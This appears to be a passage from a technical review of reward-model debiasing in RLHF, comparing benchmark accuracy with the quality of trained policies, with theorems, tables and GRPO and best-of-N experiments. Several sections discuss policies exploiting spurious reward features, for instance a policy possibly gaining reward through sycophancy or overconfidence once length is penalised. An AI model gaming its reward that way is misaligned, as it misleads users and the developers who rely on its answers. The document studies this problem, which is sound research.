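- Accuracy on bias-aligned, bias-conflicting and matched pairs, with the number of pairs of each kind.
- The amount of bias removed, measured on the same model and at the same setting as the accuracy.
- Results at several strengths of correction, because one setting may fall just short of a steep decline. In Fein and colleagues' test of stated confidence, Skywork-Qwen-8B had its best correlation, 0.39, at full strength, but only 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. They did not run the same comparison for accuracy on RewardBench 2.
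- An interval for every change in accuracy, calculated from paired results and adjusted for related items. For a retrained model, it should also cover the variation between seeds. If the study uses a non-inferiority test, it should justify the margin by the size of loss that would matter to a developer.
- Accuracy on a benchmark that the researchers did not use to build the correction, choose its strength or decide which version to publish.

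## Does benchmark accuracy predict the behaviour of the trained model?

A correction to a reward model can leave its benchmark accuracy unchanged and still produce a worse policy. Benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training generates its own and shifts towards those the reward model scores highest. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy therefore misses a failure in which removing one bias strengthens the policy's response to another.

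### From scores to answers

Developers who use PPO or GRPO usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's answer probabilities depart from the original ones. The best policy under this objective gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

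Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a long answer, 1 for confident wording and 0.5 for being correct, and β is 1. A long, hedged, correct answer scores 2.5, and a short, confident, wrong one scores 1. If both were equally likely before training, training makes the correct answer about 4.5 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing the 2 points for length, which had outweighed the point for confidence, changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, and training then makes the wrong answer about 1.6 times as likely as the correct one.

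Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They compare the two policies' average true reward and their average levels of every spurious feature the correction did not target.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
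| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In this scheme, overcorrection depends on the policy, so it can occur even if the corrected reward model is exactly neutral towards length.

### One benchmark result, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases that have the same benchmark result but different outcomes.

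Each answer in the construction has a length, a confidence level and a quality, and the true reward is its quality. The original reward model adds up all three, and the corrected model leaves out length. In the benchmark, the three properties are independent and normally distributed. The cases differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in the starting policy's answers, while the averages and spreads stay the same. The table shows the averages after training with β = 1. In the substitution case, the proof holds for any small positive correlation between length and quality, and the table uses 0.1.

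| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, original → corrected reward | Quality, original → corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

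Rewarding length also pushes the policy towards whatever other traits its longer answers tend to have. If its longer answers tend to be better, the length bias was raising quality by accident, and removing it lowers quality. Benchmark accuracy cannot reflect this loss. By the arcsine formula from the Gaussian example, the correction raises pairwise accuracy from 69.6% to 75.0% in all four cases, including the two where the policy gets worse.

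The substitution case is odd because confidence falls. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, so a policy can become less biased on both features and still count as substitution. The corrected reward also varies less, so at the same β the policy stays closer to its starting point. If the developer lowered β until both policies had moved the same distance, quality in this case would rise from 1.1 to 1.45, and the correction would count as a success with a side effect. The overcorrection case would still count as overcorrection, but its fall in quality would shrink from 0.5 to 0.09.

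The theorem holds despite these objections. If length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality, the correction lowers quality from 1.5 to 1.22 and raises confidence from 0.5 to 1.22 at equal distance.

A companion theorem shows that developers could tell the outcomes apart if they had answers from both trained policies, the true reward of each answer, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in averages, which can be calculated from this information. In practice, developers don't have the true rewards and must use a judge or a factual test instead, and their list may omit the feature that changed.

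### How far the theorem limits a developer

The impossibility theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. It also depends on the benchmark answers coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If the developer tests on the starting policy's own answers and knows β, weighting each answer by e^(r/β) estimates how the trained policy will behave. This works only for mild training. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to β, the weighted sample is as informative as an unweighted sample 37% of its size. If the standard deviation is twice β, that share is 1.8%.

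In the construction, the outcome depends on two correlations among the starting policy's answers. A developer could estimate both before training by sampling answers, measuring their length and confidence, and having someone grade their quality. The theorem rules out certifying a correction from benchmark scores alone, but this modest amount of extra data about the policy could predict the outcome in the constructed cases.

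It also concerns a single reward model and a single correction, so it doesn't imply that accuracy is useless for comparing reward models.

### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

To show substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answer and states how confident it is.

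| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strong penalty is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58).

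Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution of overconfidence for length. They reason that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, which reward models already penalize. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. They did not test whether the policy was responding more strongly to the reward for confidence, or whether it declined to answer more often.

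The 8-point penalty was also larger than necessary. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the 4-point penalty more than reversed that. The 8-point penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. With the 4-point penalty, the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was small and the intervals overlapped, so much of the harm may come from the size of the correction.

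Lamparth and colleagues did not report the penalised reward's pairwise accuracy, so their experiment does not show that a preference benchmark would have missed the problem. That accuracy might well have fallen. In one Skywork model, preferred answers scored an average of 20.2 points above rejected ones. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, about 250 extra tokens would cancel a lead of that size.

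Policies trained with a length penalty could also have learned to gain reward through sycophancy instead of length. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty might favour them. But in the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often policies abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

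### Two length corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections, the regression of Huang and colleagues and the projection of Fein and colleagues. Each reward model selected from 64 answers per prompt, generated by a small Llama model. On average, the regression nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. Results for individual models on AlpacaEval prompts varied more. Length-adjusted win rates compare the answers selected after correction with those selected before it.

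| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation with length, before → after regression | Win rate, regression | Win rate, projection | Change on RewardBench 2, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% | −2.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% | +0.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% | 0.0 |
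| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% | −0.8 |

The regression switched all three Skywork models from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K maths problems, it shifted the preference the other way, and all four recent models ended up favouring longer solutions. The accuracy of the solutions AllenAI's model chose fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

These results are stronger evidence against pooled correlations than against pairwise accuracy, which already compares answers to the same prompt. Among the four recent models, AllenAI's lost the most accuracy on RewardBench 2 after the projection and was the only one that selected worse answers, so the accuracy loss was a useful warning in this case. DeBERTa doesn't fit this pattern, but its benchmark score was close to chance. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and the two tests estimated the length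 direction from different answers.

The win rates are imperfect too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a single model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested response length changed. Most win rates in the table are within 2 points of 50%.

### Accuracy and policy quality across reward models

The most systematic test comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on versions of the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn defined the true reward, and the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute delivered:

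(J_substitute − J_start) / (J_true − J_start).

J is a policy's average true reward. If J is 1.0 for the starting policy, 2.5 for the policy trained on the substitute and 3.0 for the policy trained directly on the true reward, training on the substitute achieved 75% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. For each true reward, Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies and recorded the rank of the policy from the most accurate substitute. The reciprocal of that rank averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for always coming second and 0.31 for choosing at random. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

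Using benchmark answers written by the starting policy lowered the correlation to 0.64 under best-of-N selection and raised it to 0.65 under PPO. This mixed result is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks fail mainly because other models wrote their answers, though the policy's answers also change during training. Matching the subject helped under best-of-N selection, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with maths performance, but under PPO that correlation was only 0.15.

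Wen and colleagues trained their reward models on data with different numbers of random label errors. Debiasing changes a reward model's errors systematically, for instance on every pair whose responses differ in length, so the same change in accuracy may affect the policy differently.

Smaller comparisons show more extreme mismatches between benchmark accuracy and policy performance. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) gave the lowest average downstream performance, and one that scored 73.6 gave the highest. Lamparth and colleagues caution that the averages spanned only 1.2 points, came from single runs, and involved different KL penalties. For comparison, switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised coding performance by an average of 2.9 points.

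RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) reports that a high score on the benchmark may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. A benchmark that scores only the reward model cannot detect this mismatch.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that training depends on reward variance as well as accuracy. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores vary among the answers a policy is likely to give. If the scores are nearly equal, the training signal is weak and the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

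They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. It grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give a poor, a fair or a good answer. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. A second scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 and gets one of the three pairs wrong. The second model's reward variance is over 1,200 times as large, so the lower bound on training time is about 11 times as high with the first model.

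Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, and that the best reward model for one starting policy may be a poor choice for another. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores for different answers were further apart.

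Debiasing can reduce reward variance without changing the ranking. For example, removing the hedging direction from one Skywork model cut its average score differences by about three-quarters. If scores for the policy's own answers shrank by the same proportion, their variance would fall about 15-fold and the lower bound on training time would rise about 2.5-fold. Developers often rescale rewards before training, which would undo a uniform shrinkage but not one that was much larger on some prompts than on others.

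### Policies trained on debiased reward models

Several debiasing studies measured both accuracy and policy quality. The table shows how each correction changed both measures relative to the uncorrected reward model. AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

| Correction | Change in accuracy | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, balanced RLCD | −6.9 | Preferred to the original policy in 44% of comparisons |
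| Singhal and colleagues, balanced Stack | −8.1 | Preferred in 57% |
| Bu and colleagues, balanced WebGPT | −3.2 | Won 25%, lost 45% |
| Bu and colleagues, ODIN | −4.3 | Won 28%, lost 31% |
| Bu and colleagues, ALBM | +1.0 | Won 37%, lost 28% |
| Liu and colleagues, shuffled answers | +3.5 | AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, rewritten answers | +2.0 | AlpacaEval win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% |

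Accuracy and policy performance change in the same direction in six of the seven rows, but the sizes of the changes match poorly. Balancing lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward models by similar amounts on RLCD and Stack, but the policy got worse on one and better on the other. Kim and colleagues' corrected reward model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, yet the policy trained with it had a win rate more than double the 17.0% measured before reinforcement learning. The reward model must have distinguished between that policy's answers in a useful way that RewardBench did not measure.

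These studies show that debiasing can produce better policies, though they are not a random sample, since researchers are more likely to publish a correction that improved their policies. The evidence includes human judgments as well as those of language models. People preferred the policy trained with the two-expert design of *Loose lips sink ships* in 57.5% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. CIRM and DIR also mostly improved the policies trained with them, and BiasReducer did not noticeably harm its policies.

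Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases and concluded that none had shown success by the survey's standard. For five of the methods, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes only from the best-of-N re-test. Another twelve papers reported better policies but did not check enough other spurious features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on policy quality. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence stated in the policy's answers.

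Their standard is strict. If a study didn't measure confidence, substitution could have happened, but the missing measurement isn't evidence that it did. A policy that improved overall may also be worth having even if another bias grew slightly. The survey still shows that little is known about side effects.

Accuracy is also still useful for screening. Wen and colleagues found a positive correlation under both training methods, and Razin and colleagues agree that a less accurate reward model is more likely to reward changes that don't improve the true reward. A large drop in accuracy on matched pairs is a good reason to reject a correction before training a policy with it, though a small drop, or none, is a much weaker reason to accept one.

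### Testing the correction on a policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and corrected reward models to select or train answers, then comparing the results. Their main recommendations are:

- Run best-of-N selection or a short PPO or GRPO run, and estimate the true reward with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
- Measure at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, whichever bias the correction targets.
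- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward model, the correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed real information about quality.

Best-of-N selection takes the least compute of these tests. The re-test on AlpacaEval prompts needed no training, only 64 answers to each of 512 held-out prompts (about 33,000 in total) from a model with 1 billion parameters. But best-of-N selection can only choose among answers that the starting policy already gives. PPO can move the policy much further, and Wen and colleagues found its results harder to predict, so a developer who plans to use PPO also needs at least a short PPO run.
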